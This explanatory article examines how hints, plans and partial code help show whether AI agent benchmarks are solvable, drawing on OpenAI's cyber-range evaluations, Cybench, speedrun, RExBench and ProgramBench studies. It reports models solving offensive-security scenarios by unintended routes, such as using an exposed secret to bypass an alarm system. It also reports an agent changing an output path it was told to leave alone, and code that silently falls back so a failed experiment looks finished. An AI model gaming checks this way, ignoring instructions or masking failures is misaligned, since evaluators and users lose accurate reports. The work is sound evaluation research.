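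The pattern has exceptions. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that prompts optimised for one model improved another in 31 of 49 pairs. In *WikiSkill* (2026), instructions developed with a small model lowered that model's score on one benchmark from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. All these experiments concern general advice for many problems, whereas the Memphis hint applies to a single task, so they show only that a poor fit between hint and model is plausible. Nobody can predict from a hint's text how much a given model will gain from it.

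The two agents in Memphis also ran in different harnesses, and Sol wrote 109,000 to 301,000 output tokens per hinted trial, while no Opus trial exceeded 92,000. Some of Sol's advantage may come from the extra work. A hint revised around Opus's mistakes, with the same number of revisions, would help separate these explanations.

Opus's results show how easily a failed hint can mislead. In its first round, Opus delivered an average of 1.6 lamps both with and without the hint. On seed 10, it delivered none in three trials with the hint. A designer who saw only those trials might have suspected that the seed was broken, but Sol delivered ten lamps on it.

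### Three roles for one model, and the real city

Sol acted as the main agent, simulated the world and graded the results. It might give clearer instructions to workers played by another instance of itself, or describe its lamps in a way that makes a grader running the same model more likely to accept them. Without the hint, Opus averaged 2.2, within the range of Sol's three rounds (1.0 to 2.4). Ahmed and Khalil call this weak evidence against a large effect. The evidence is weaker still for the hinted trials, where Sol delivered an average of 4.6 more lamps than Opus. Ahmed and Khalil did not test a different model as the simulated world. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing the model that played the user moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

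The grader also has less evidence than a test suite that runs a program. The lamps are simulated, so the grader infers from the recorded parts and connections whether each one would light. The human reviewer noted that lamps in three hinted trials counted although no worker had tested them under power, which the grading standard allows.

Whether the same plan would work in Cairo is a separate matter. Ahmed and Khalil derive a limit on how far a simulated score can be from a real one:

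|J(real) − J(simulated)| ≤ R × (E[ε₁] + E[ε₂] + … + E[εₙ])

J is an agent's expected number of lamps, and R is the largest number the budget could buy. At each step, ε is the largest difference between any outcome's probability in the real city and in the simulator, and E averages ε over the situations the agent would reach in the real city. The limit is loose because, over 200 steps, an average ε of only 0.005 makes it equal to R, which rules out nothing. The researchers did not estimate ε, so they claim no numerical guarantee.

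The formula still shows that a simulator needs to be accurate in the situations the agent actually reaches. Memphis is built from an unhinted attempt, but a hinted agent does things that Sol never did in Cairo. In the real attempt, the technician next to the LED shop wired the first light, and Sol sent the later batch to someone across the city. The nine-lamp plan relies on the first technician to wire the whole batch, and the simulated limit of 8 to 19 lights a day comes from the researchers' ranges, not from anything the workers observed. The simulator could also be too strict, because workers can't find a shop that is missing from the facts file.

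Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that they don't know whether a high score in Memphis would carry over to real workers. They have one real attempt to compare against, which Sol made without the hint.

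## Cybersecurity exercises run unaided, with a plan, and with partial code

Ahmed and Khalil tested only one level of help, so when Opus gained little from it, they could not say how much more help the model would have needed. OpenAI's tests of hacking ability used two levels, a rough plan and partial code. OpenAI (2025) introduced these levels in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the report on behaviour and risks released with those models in April 2025.

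### Two networks and three configurations

The tests run in a cyber range, an emulated computer network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack. The first scenario, Online Retailer, imitates the network of a small web shop. The agent starts on one machine and must complete a chain of steps through several systems to reach sensitive data in the shop's cloud storage. The second, Simple Privilege Escalation, has only two machines, and OpenAI deliberately made it easier.

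None of the individual steps in Online Retailer is new. OpenAI says the exercise is still hard because the agent does not know where the weaknesses are, has to exploit them in real software, and has to work out the right order.

OpenAI ran both scenarios in three configurations:

- Normal: the agent receives the goal and a key for logging in.
- With Hints: OpenAI also provides a rough plan.
- With Solver Code: OpenAI provides partial code that the agent can use to solve the scenario.

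Each configuration had 30 trials for Online Retailer and 16 for Simple Privilege Escalation. The main metric was pass@12 for the first two configurations and pass@1 for the runs with solver code.

No model solved either scenario unaided or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both.

### Why the rates cannot be subtracted

Subtracting one configuration's rate from another's would not measure the effect of the help, because pass@12 and pass@1 are different quantities. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then

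pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@12 of 46%. If the solver code raised its chance per attempt to 46%, its pass@1 with code would equal its unaided pass@12. The difference between the two scores would be zero, although the agent had become nine times as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

Pass@12 also jumps in large steps when there are few trials. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of 12 recorded trials that contain at least one success. One lucky success therefore gives a pass@12 of 40% with 30 trials and 75% with 16.

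The choice of metrics can't have created the gap in the April results. The first two configurations produced no successes, which is 0% under either metric, and the runs with code used the stricter metric. Measuring the size of the gain would require pass@1 in all three configurations.

### What the plan and the code supplied

The successful runs with code show that the machines worked, the weaknesses were exploitable, and an agent could reach the goal. The more of the solution the code contained, the less these runs show beyond what a reference run would. OpenAI called the code partial, but four months later it dropped this configuration "due to the ease of the task", which suggests that the code left its newer models little to work out.

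Like any strong hint, the code can't show that the scenarios are fair, because it could have contained something an unguided agent had no way to find, such as a password.

The plan identified the relevant components and their rough order, which addressed two of the three reasons OpenAI gave for the difficulty. Agents still had to carry out the exploitation themselves, so those with the plan should get further than unaided agents and then fail at an exploit.

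OpenAI could check this because it also scored milestones, by searching the record of each trial for signs that the agent had reached intermediate points, such as finding a randomly generated password. In Online Retailer, unaided models found the first servers but rarely got much further. With the plan, they did much better but got stuck where they had to gain control of the web server. OpenAI found the same pattern in July 2025, when it repeated the tests for ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer.

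The milestone charts show that every agent stops at the exploit, but they can't show whether that step is hard or broken. When given partial code, o3 and o4-mini got past it, so the exploit is hard but possible.

OpenAI acknowledges that milestones are a rough measure. It left out some necessary steps because they were hard to detect automatically, and the milestones it kept differ in difficulty. An agent can also reach a milestone without doing the work that should lead to it. ChatGPT agent identified a user name on the web server more often than the other models did, but OpenAI thinks it was probably guessing. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but still failed because it could not carry out the final exploit.

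Three older models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, struggled with Online Retailer even when they had the code. OpenAI found that they did not always read it properly. The newer models stayed focused on the goal more easily and were better at running complex commands on the remote network. In the smaller scenario, o1 and o3-mini succeeded with the code.

If OpenAI had tested only the older models, Online Retailer might have looked broken. Similarly, a designer who saw only Opus's trials might have thought one seed of Memphis was broken. The record of a failed attempt should therefore show whether the agent used the help and, if so, where it stopped.

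### A risk judgement that needed working exercises

OpenAI designed the three configurations to examine how much help a model needs, and did not present them as a check on the exercises. Because neither model could solve a scenario without solver code, OpenAI did not consider either model a high risk for autonomous cyber operations.

That judgement still depends on exercises that work. A broken exercise makes a model look less capable than it is, and therefore safer in a risk assessment. The runs with partial code rule out the simplest form of this error, in which the network cannot be attacked at all.

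Other tests in the same system card lack that support. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI, had four hard challenges that neither model solved, and OpenAI's summary mentions no runs with help. Pattern Labs did examine how the models failed and found, for example, that a model sometimes treated a small setback as a serious one and changed its whole strategy. This is evidence of a real weakness in the model, but it does not show that all four challenges can be solved.

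### The same exercises in later system cards

OpenAI reduced the help as its models improved. In the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), OpenAI expanded the range from two scenarios to five, ran 30 trials of each, and kept only the Normal and With Hints configurations. By December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeded, and reported no results with hints. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) used the same rule for passing.

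The table gives the least help with which any model in each system card solved the two original scenarios.

| System card | Configurations reported | Online Retailer | Simple Privilege Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Goal only, plan, code | Code | Code |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Goal only, plan, code | Code | Code |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Goal only, plan | Plan | None |
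| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Pass or fail, no hinted runs | None | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Pass or fail, no hinted runs | None | None |

ChatGPT agent was the first to solve the smaller scenario unaided. It failed all 16 trials in July and succeeded in one of 30 in August. OpenAI attributes the change to the larger number of trials. That is plausible, because an agent that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

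In August, gpt-5-thinking-mini, the smaller of the two GPT-5 models tested, solved Simple Privilege Escalation twice in 30 unaided trials and consistently with the plan. With the plan, it was also the first model to solve Online Retailer without solver code. The larger gpt-5-thinking solved neither original scenario unaided. With the plan, it solved only the easier one, and infrequently. OpenAI says this is probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts.

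Solving Online Retailer with the plan is stronger evidence than the earlier solves with code, because the model had to work out the exploit itself. By December, three models had passed both original scenarios, apparently with no help. This supports the evidence from the April code runs that the exercises worked and the scores of zero reflected the models' limits. It also suggests that the scenarios are fair, since an agent could find what it needed. However, OpenAI reorganised the set of scenarios in November 2025 and did not describe how the later models solved these two.

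Dropping the code runs made it harder to tell whether new scenarios were difficult or broken. OpenAI reported that neither GPT-5 model succeeded on one of them, Taint Shared Content, with or without the plan. A run with code would have been useful, because the old scenarios being easy with code doesn't show that a new one works. In December, all three models in the comparison passed Taint Shared Content.

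### Solves by unintended routes

A solve is evidence that a task works as intended only if the agent solved it the intended way. By February 2026, the range had 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of them. In three scenarios, a model had at some point found an unintended solution.

GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve Leaked Token, using an unintended path. OpenAI closed the path, and GPT-5.3-Codex then failed the scenario. (The text of the February card credits the earlier solve to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the tables in both cards show that model failing.) Neither card records a solve of the repaired version, so Leaked Token is in effect an all-fail task again.

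The other two cases involved a logging service that accidentally exposed secrets. In HTTPS Oracle, GPT-5.3-Codex used the service to get a password it was supposed to recover by finding a flaw in how a web server implements its encryption. After OpenAI fixed the logging service, the model found the flaw as intended.

In EDR Evasion, where an agent must avoid setting off too many alarms, the model used an exposed secret to get around the alarm system. The model failed the task after this flaw was fixed.

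No model in the February table passed EDR Evasion or another new scenario, CA/DNS Hijacking. Leaked Token also has no valid solve on record, and OpenAI reported no guided runs for any of the three. Runs with a plan or partial code would help show whether these scenarios are hard or broken, particularly the two that OpenAI had to repair.

OpenAI did report guided runs for a fourth scenario, Binary Exploitation, in which the agent must work out how a compiled program functions and then exploit it. Earlier models solved it only when given the memory addresses that the exploit needed. These runs showed that the rest of the scenario worked. GPT-5.3-Codex later solved it without the addresses, which showed that an agent could find them itself.

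Firewall Evasion also raised a doubt about fairness. Its intended solution relies on a vulnerability from 2025, and its designers had expected agents to have web access. OpenAI ran it without browsing, which made the task harder than the designers had planned, but GPT-5.3-Codex still found the vulnerability by investigating the service directly.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability at launch. OpenAI described this as a precaution, because success on the range and its two other cyber benchmarks is necessary for that level but does not prove it. The range has no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave all three GPT-5.6 models the High level in July and reported that two of them, Sol and Terra, could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets.

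Sometimes a later model solves a task without hints, which resolves the doubt about whether the task was broken. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex solved anything in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of its 11 scenarios. If Irregular had not changed those seven in the meantime, they were solvable all along. Waiting for a better model takes no work from the designer, but it leaves the earlier zeros unexplained while people are relying on them.

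### Cybench and its subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, offers a different form of guidance. It contains 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams exploit weaknesses in a system to obtain a secret string, the flag. It divides each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag. The answer to the last question is always the flag itself, so the success rate on that question can be compared with the unguided solve rate.

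The questions can help an agent even if it answers them incorrectly. In one task, the second question asks which file contains a vulnerability, and the third question names that file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but still found the flag.

These are the results for eight models, each with one attempt per task. The last column is the average share of subtasks each model answered correctly.

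| Model | Flag, unguided | Flag, with subtasks | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70b Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

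Guidance raised four scores, left one unchanged and lowered three. Each drop was 2.5 percentage points, or one task out of 40, so chance could easily explain it. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task in each of four agent set-ups and counted the best attempt. Guidance raised the score in six of those eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two.

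The guided and unguided runs differed in step budget as well as information, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of guidance. An unguided agent had up to 15 steps per task, while an agent with subtasks had up to five per question. Cybench has 171 subtasks, according to *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, so guided agents had up to about 21 steps per task on average. But they had only five for the final question, which may have hurt an agent that still had most of the work to do.

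Models solved harder tasks when given subtasks. Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition. Without subtasks, no model solved a task that had taken longer than 11 minutes. With subtasks, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its best set-up with three attempts, solved one that had taken just over two hours.

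The first team to solve the hardest task took almost 25 hours. No model solved it, even with subtasks that pointed to the required technique. Those failures don't cast much doubt on the task, because there was other evidence that it worked. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task and set up automatic tests to rerun it, because many published competition challenges can't be built or solved. The scripts check that the tasks still work in Cybench's own environment. Human teams had also solved the original challenges without subtasks, which is good evidence that the challenges were fair in the competition.

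Zhang and colleagues introduced subtasks to give partial credit. In the table, o1-preview solved the largest share of subtasks but found no more flags with guidance than without it. Like the milestones in OpenAI's range, subtasks measure progress that a solve rate does not capture, but progress on the early steps does not predict success on the last one.

### Cybench scores since 2024

The strongest models now solve most of Cybench without subtasks. *CT0* tested models on a subset of 33 Cybench tasks, with up to three attempts at each. A model called alias3 solved 28, and GPT-5.5 solved 27. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that Cybench scores rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months.

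Weaker models are still far behind. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models solved between 17% and 27% of the 40 tasks with ten attempts at each. Published scores come from different versions of the benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, ran 39 tasks and averaged three independent runs of each. The public leaderboard has sometimes been out of date. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found a top score of 22.5% on it, although Anthropic had already reported about 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

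In *CT0*, the best model in the guided subtask test scored 56.1%, while the leading models reached 80% or more on whole tasks without guidance. *CT0* warns that the two results are not comparable, so the lower score is not evidence that guidance hurts performance. The subtask test allows one attempt at each question on a small budget and counts every question, whereas the whole-task test allows three attempts of up to 300 interactions each and counts only flags.

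## Research coding tasks that stay hard even with detailed hints

When OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini partial code for its hacking exercises, both models finished them. But in two 2025 benchmarks of AI research coding, agents failed most of the time even with pseudocode or step-by-step instructions.

An agent can fail a research task because it fails to identify the right change or because it can't turn that change into working code. A hint that describes the change removes the first cause. If the task works and the hint is accurate, the remaining failures come from implementation.

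### A contest with known answers

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, as fast as possible. Entrants train the model on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors until its prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to a target. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than three. Each record comes with its training script and a summary of the changes.

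Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ROSTrans, turned the contest into 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In each task, an agent receives the script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The changes to reproduce include a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), more compact number formats and a different attention mechanism. The researchers left out one record whose gain came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the scripts use.

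The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

fraction recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − record time)

Suppose the old record took 300 seconds and the next one took 240. An agent whose script takes 270 seconds has saved 30 of the 60 seconds, so it scores 0.5. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches the new record scores 1.

An average of 0.4 could come from agents that fully reproduced two records in five or from agents that got 40% of the way on every record, so it is not the same as a solve rate of 40%. The average also gives every record the same weight, although the gains differ widely. By the contest's own times, one record saved 130 seconds and the last saved only 3.5. An agent could therefore score 0.5 on the last task by saving less than two seconds, and small variations in running time affect the score far more on that task.

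### Three hint formats

Each task has three hints that describe the same change:

- Pseudocode outlines the main changes to the algorithm and leaves out details of the implementation.
- A text description explains in ordinary language what changed, why it helped and what technical problems it raised.
- A mini-paper presents the change as a short scientific article, with an abstract, a method section, code fragments and results.

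DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models in the experiment, drafted all the hints. It wrote the pseudocode from the contest's summary and the differences between the two scripts, and the text description from both full scripts. For the mini-paper, it also received the other two hints and was told to include the pseudocode and write so that a competent engineer could easily implement the changes. The researchers then checked the drafts by hand and corrected them where necessary.

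The check missed some errors in the hints. The text description for the first task includes a learning rate increase from 0.0015 to 0.0018, which is wrongly described as threefold. The mini-paper for the same task lists results for a 355-million-parameter model, although the contest does not involve training one. Neither error would stop a careful engineer, but faulty hints could have caused some of the failures under guidance.

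### How much speed the agents recovered

Zhao and colleagues ran each of the four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with five search methods. The simplest method makes independent attempts and keeps the best. The others build on earlier attempts, and two of them also try to repair broken ones. With six hint conditions and three repeats, there were 6,840 runs, averaging about ten hours each.

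Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The table shows the results with hints, averaged over the five search methods, with the best method's score in brackets.

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.41 (0.43) | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.13 (0.18) |
| Text description | 0.20 (0.26) | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.09 (0.14) |
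| Mini-paper | 0.16 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.24) | 0.18 (0.34) |
| Pseudocode and text | 0.33 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.28) | 0.19 (0.24) | 0.16 (0.30) |
| All three | 0.36 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.41) | 0.20 (0.26) | 0.23 (0.31) |

Even the best combination recovered less than half of the speedup. These averages also overstate the typical performance of some models. When Zhao and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the runs, Gemini and Claude scored close to zero. Claude sometimes wrote much faster scripts, but it wrote many more that crashed. Gemini's scripts crashed least often, but they seldom contained the faster methods that the hints described.

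### Hints that lowered the score

DeepSeek-R1 generally recovered less with any single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complex changes described in the hints and produced faulty code, whereas without hints it often left the script almost unchanged.

With o3-mini, adding the text description to the pseudocode lowered the average from 0.41 to 0.33. The mini-paper alone gave 0.16, although its drafting instructions required including the pseudocode. For this model, the form of the hint mattered at least as much as how much of the solution it revealed. Zhao and colleagues think o3-mini may make poor use of long prompts and DeepSeek-R1 may benefit from them, but they didn't test this, for example by padding the pseudocode with irrelevant text.

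Missing knowledge was another possible explanation for the failures. One record depends on FlexAttention, a PyTorch module released in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it in training. The researchers added an introduction to the module with usage examples. The score on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini and from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1. These drops are small, but they provide no evidence that a lack of documentation limited the agents.

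How much the hints helped also depended on the starting script. In another experiment, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build each record on its own earlier work instead of the human script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered about 60% of the second. A hint describes a change to a particular piece of code, so it helps less once the agent's code no longer resembles the code the hint was written for.

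### Why these failures do not cast doubt on the tasks

There is strong evidence that the speedrunning tasks work. Zhao and colleagues ran every human record three times on their own hardware and got nearly the same times as the contest had reported. The records are unusually good reference solutions because contest entrants wrote them before the benchmark existed, so nobody had fitted them to the grader.

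The grader is also unlikely to reject a good solution for looking unfamiliar. It measures how long a script takes to reach the target, so an agent can earn credit with a method that no entrant used. The instruction includes the restrictions, such as not changing the data settings or logging commands and not installing new packages.

The remaining explanation is that agents could not implement the changes described to them. Two further results support this. Agents whose code was closer to the human record tended to recover more of the speedup, and most first attempts in the simplest search method crashed. Some of the models may have seen the records in training, which would have made the tasks easier.

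By contrast, the main obstacle in Hong and colleagues' hardest visual puzzles was finding the idea. In the speedrunning tasks, the best model recovered roughly twice as much of the speedup when given pseudocode, but still missed about 60% of it. It is uncertain how much of that shortfall is due to implementation alone, because pseudocode omits details that an engineer would have to work out.

### RExBench: extending published research

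Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they ran the hint experiment in *RExBench* to confirm that the tasks were possible and to find out where the difficulty lay.

The benchmark has 12 tasks, each an extension of a published AI paper. The agent receives the paper, its code and an instruction from an expert in the field. One task builds on WinoDict, a study of whether language models can learn an invented word from a definition in the prompt. The agent must replace the invented words with real English words, chosen by how common they are, and rerun the experiment to test whether a word's existing meaning interferes with learning the new one. The instruction supplies the hypothesis and the experimental design, so even an unguided agent only has to implement them.

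An expert first implemented each extension, and at least one other team member validated the code and its results. An agent succeeds if its code produces the same numbers. If results vary between runs, the agent's must fall within two standard deviations of the average of five runs of the expert's code.

That band is narrow. If the results are normally distributed, a band estimated from only five runs would exclude about one correct run in seven. Edwards and colleagues did not observe the grader rejecting any correct implementation, and an error rate of one in seven would lower a solve rate but not reduce it to zero.

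The hints come in two levels:

- Location hints tell the agent where to look. They may name the function to edit, point to the file that explains a setting, or give a value that is hard to find in the material.
- Step-by-step hints break the expert's solution into concrete stages. An agent that receives them also gets the location hints.

Edwards and colleagues say that location hints cover information the agent already has, and that nothing in the expert's solution depends on outside information. That isn't true of most hints, and it means that success with location hints is evidence that a task is fair as well as solvable.

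### What the hints changed

The evaluation covered 12 agents, pairing each of six models with two frameworks, Aider and OpenHands. Aider edits code in a single pass, while OpenHands works through many steps and can search and read files. Each agent attempted each task five times per hint level. No agent could run Python, so they all submitted untested code.

These are the success rates with OpenHands, which generally did better:

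| Model | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 22% | 13% |
| o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The best agent's success rate rose from 33% (20 of 60 attempts) to 43% (26 of 60). Six of the 12 agents did worse with step-by-step hints than with location hints alone, four did better and two did the same. Many of these differences amount to only a few attempts.

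Edwards and colleagues found that agents that had no success without hints tended to gain less from them, and concluded that an agent needs some basic competence to use a hint. DeepSeek-R1 often spent so long reasoning that it produced no code, and a better task description would not necessarily fix that.

### Detailed hints that misfired

Averages over 12 tasks hide large effects in both directions. The table adds up the published results for six tasks across 14 agents, which are the original 12 and two that use a later model, Claude 4.5 Opus. Each figure is the number of successes in 70 attempts.

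| Task | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain then Translate | 14 | 19 | 45 |
| Entity Tracking | 11 | 37 | 14 |
| CheckEval | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Re-reading | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Reasoning or Reciting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VariErr-NLI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step-by-step hints more than doubled the number of successes on Explain then Translate, and no agent did worse with them than with location hints. On Entity Tracking, eight of the 14 agents did worse with step-by-step hints and none did better. Opus with OpenHands went from five successes in five attempts to none, although its code ran without errors every time.

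The Othello task offers a possible explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands solved it every time with no hints or with location hints, but never with step-by-step hints. Edwards and colleagues found that the detailed hint called for an existing helper function, which the agent could not use correctly. With less guidance, the agent had written the same logic itself. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the detailed hint and succeeded every time, so the hint was accurate but led the weaker model away from a solution it could manage.

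Entity Tracking may be a similar case, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it in all five attempts with the detailed hint. But when a hint lowers so many agents' scores, the designer should check its wording before treating the failures as evidence about the agents.

### Two tasks that nobody solved

None of the original 12 agents solved CheckEval, Re-reading, Reasoning or Reciting, or VariErr-NLI without hints. Attempts with hints showed that two of these tasks are solvable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved CheckEval in two of five attempts with location hints, and o4-mini did the same on Re-reading. Opus later solved Re-reading once without hints.

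Reasoning or Reciting and VariErr-NLI remain unsolved after 210 attempts each. The hint experiment therefore worked as a solvability check for the other ten tasks, counting those that agents had already solved without hints. The only evidence that the two unsolved tasks can be solved is the expert's own solution, so it is still unclear whether they are fair.

Agents fail the two tasks in different ways. In VariErr-NLI, most submissions crashed or never produced results. At least one failure was clearly the agent's fault, because GPT-5 changed an output path it had been told to leave alone, so the grader could not find the results.

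Reasoning or Reciting is more puzzling. With step-by-step hints, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus, all under OpenHands, produced code that ran in every attempt, but none of their 15 submissions matched the expert's numbers. The agents edited only 40% of the files the expert had changed, which suggests they may have been missing the same part of the task. The cause could also be a detail missing from both the instruction and the hints. Having a second expert attempt the task from the instruction alone, as Dan and colleagues did for their repaired tasks, could show which explanation is right.

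### Where the implementations went wrong

Edwards and colleagues separated failures into code that crashed and code that ran but gave the wrong result. The crashes often came from invalid values, such as an incorrect prompt format for a model. Many others were empty submissions, mainly from aider with o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1.

Where the two strongest agents' code ran but gave the wrong result, a manual review found about twice as many logic errors as wrong values, such as a bad setting or path. Of 24 errors, 16 were rated easy to fix, four moderately difficult and four hard. If most of the failures needed only one small correction, an agent that could test its code might have avoided many of them.

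Some programs never carried out the extension. In the Mission Impossible task, both agents misused a software library. Their code caught the resulting error and fell back on the original paper's method, so the script finished normally and the new experiment had no effect. The stronger models produced more of these silent failures because more of their code ran. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had six cases of code that ran but gave the wrong result, and Claude 4 Sonnet had 24.

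This review traces failures to particular mistakes in the agents' code, which supports the view that the low scores reflect the agents' limits. A statistical analysis also supports this view, since success was lower when the expert's solution had more lines, while codebase size and the paper's citation count had no significant effect. With only 12 tasks, though, one or two unusual ones could considerably affect that result.

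### Newer models

Claude 4.5 Opus is the newest model with a published result on all 12 RExBench tasks. Edwards and colleagues report that, with OpenHands, its success rate was 42% without hints, 62% with location hints and 50% with step-by-step hints. The first two figures may be slightly too high because they include successes on one task, Instruction Tuning, for which the same results list no attempt whose code ran. Without those successes, the rates would be 37% and 58%. Even at the lower rates, Claude 4.5 Opus, which came out within months of the models tested originally, far exceeded their best score with hints.

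Edwards has since adapted two of the tasks, Othello and COGS, for Harbor, a framework for running benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved Othello in all three attempts at each version. It solved COGS in two of three attempts at the original and all three at the adaptation. Earlier models had already solved both tasks without hints, so these results are little evidence about the harder tasks.

As of October 2026, no newer model appears to have a published score on the 19 speedrunning tasks. A different benchmark, NanoGPT-Bench, uses the same contest to measure what share of five months of human progress an agent can recover with a fixed amount of compute. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader in May 2026, with 9.3%. That figure covers a long series of improvements, so it is not comparable with scores on single steps.

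*D2K-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to turn expert designs into fast programs for graphics processors, provides better evidence about implementation for recent models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct programs for all 26 tasks with and without guidance, so a solve rate based on correctness alone would have shown no benefit from guidance for them. But across the models tested, guidance raised the share of tasks on which a correct program passed each of three speed thresholds.

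## Two coding benchmarks disputed over missing information

Some hints, unlike the location hints in RExBench, supply information that the task leaves out. Success with such a hint is evidence only that the task is solvable. Critics have found missing information in two coding benchmarks, ProgramBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and both disputes show how a successful guided run could make an unfair task look fair.

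### Rebuilding a program from the outside

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rebuild 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent receives the finished program and its documentation. It can run the program on any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. It must write new code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. The grader runs hidden tests on the result, a median of 770 per task.

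An agent solves a task only if its program passes every test. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

Scoring of this kind produces zeros even for good attempts. If an agent had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, its chance of passing them all would be

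0.995^770 ≈ 2%

Real tests are not independent, because one misunderstanding can fail many of them at once. But the calculation shows how far a nearly correct program can be from solving the task. A single test of something the agent could not have known is also enough to make a task score zero on every attempt.

### The argument that every task is solvable

Yang and colleagues base their case that the tasks are solvable on how they built them. An agent wrote the tests by running the original program and recording what it did. The researchers then ran each test on the original several times and discarded any it did not pass consistently. Every reference program therefore passes its own tests, and an agent attempting a task can see the output a test expects by running the same command. The researchers did not test people on the benchmark, but they estimate that an average task could take a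 person or a team days, weeks or even months.

They also consider whether a program written in one language can always be rebuilt in another. They argue that it can, because the Church-Turing thesis implies that all general-purpose programming languages can compute the same things.

To make the tasks fair, Yang and colleagues supplied images, audio and other files that an agent could not easily create for itself, and left out programs that need the internet, such as a Wikipedia reader. They identified five programs whose numerical output might depend on implementation details, and found no tests that checked such output. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation.

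Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The reference programs pass because the researchers removed the tests those programs failed. Similarly, the reference solutions in ROSTrans passed because its researchers repaired them until they did. The Church-Turing thesis shows that a matching program exists, but not that an agent can find out what the program has to match. An agent can see the expected output by running the same command only if it knows which command to run.

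### Two subcommands in seqtk

The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives an example in which the agent would not know about some of the behavior that the hidden tests check. The task is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences that does different jobs depending on the subcommand. According to the post, the tests use two subcommands, which it spells hrum and kfreq, that do not appear in the documentation the agent receives. The post compares this to a backdoor, where a program behaves normally until someone enters a secret string.

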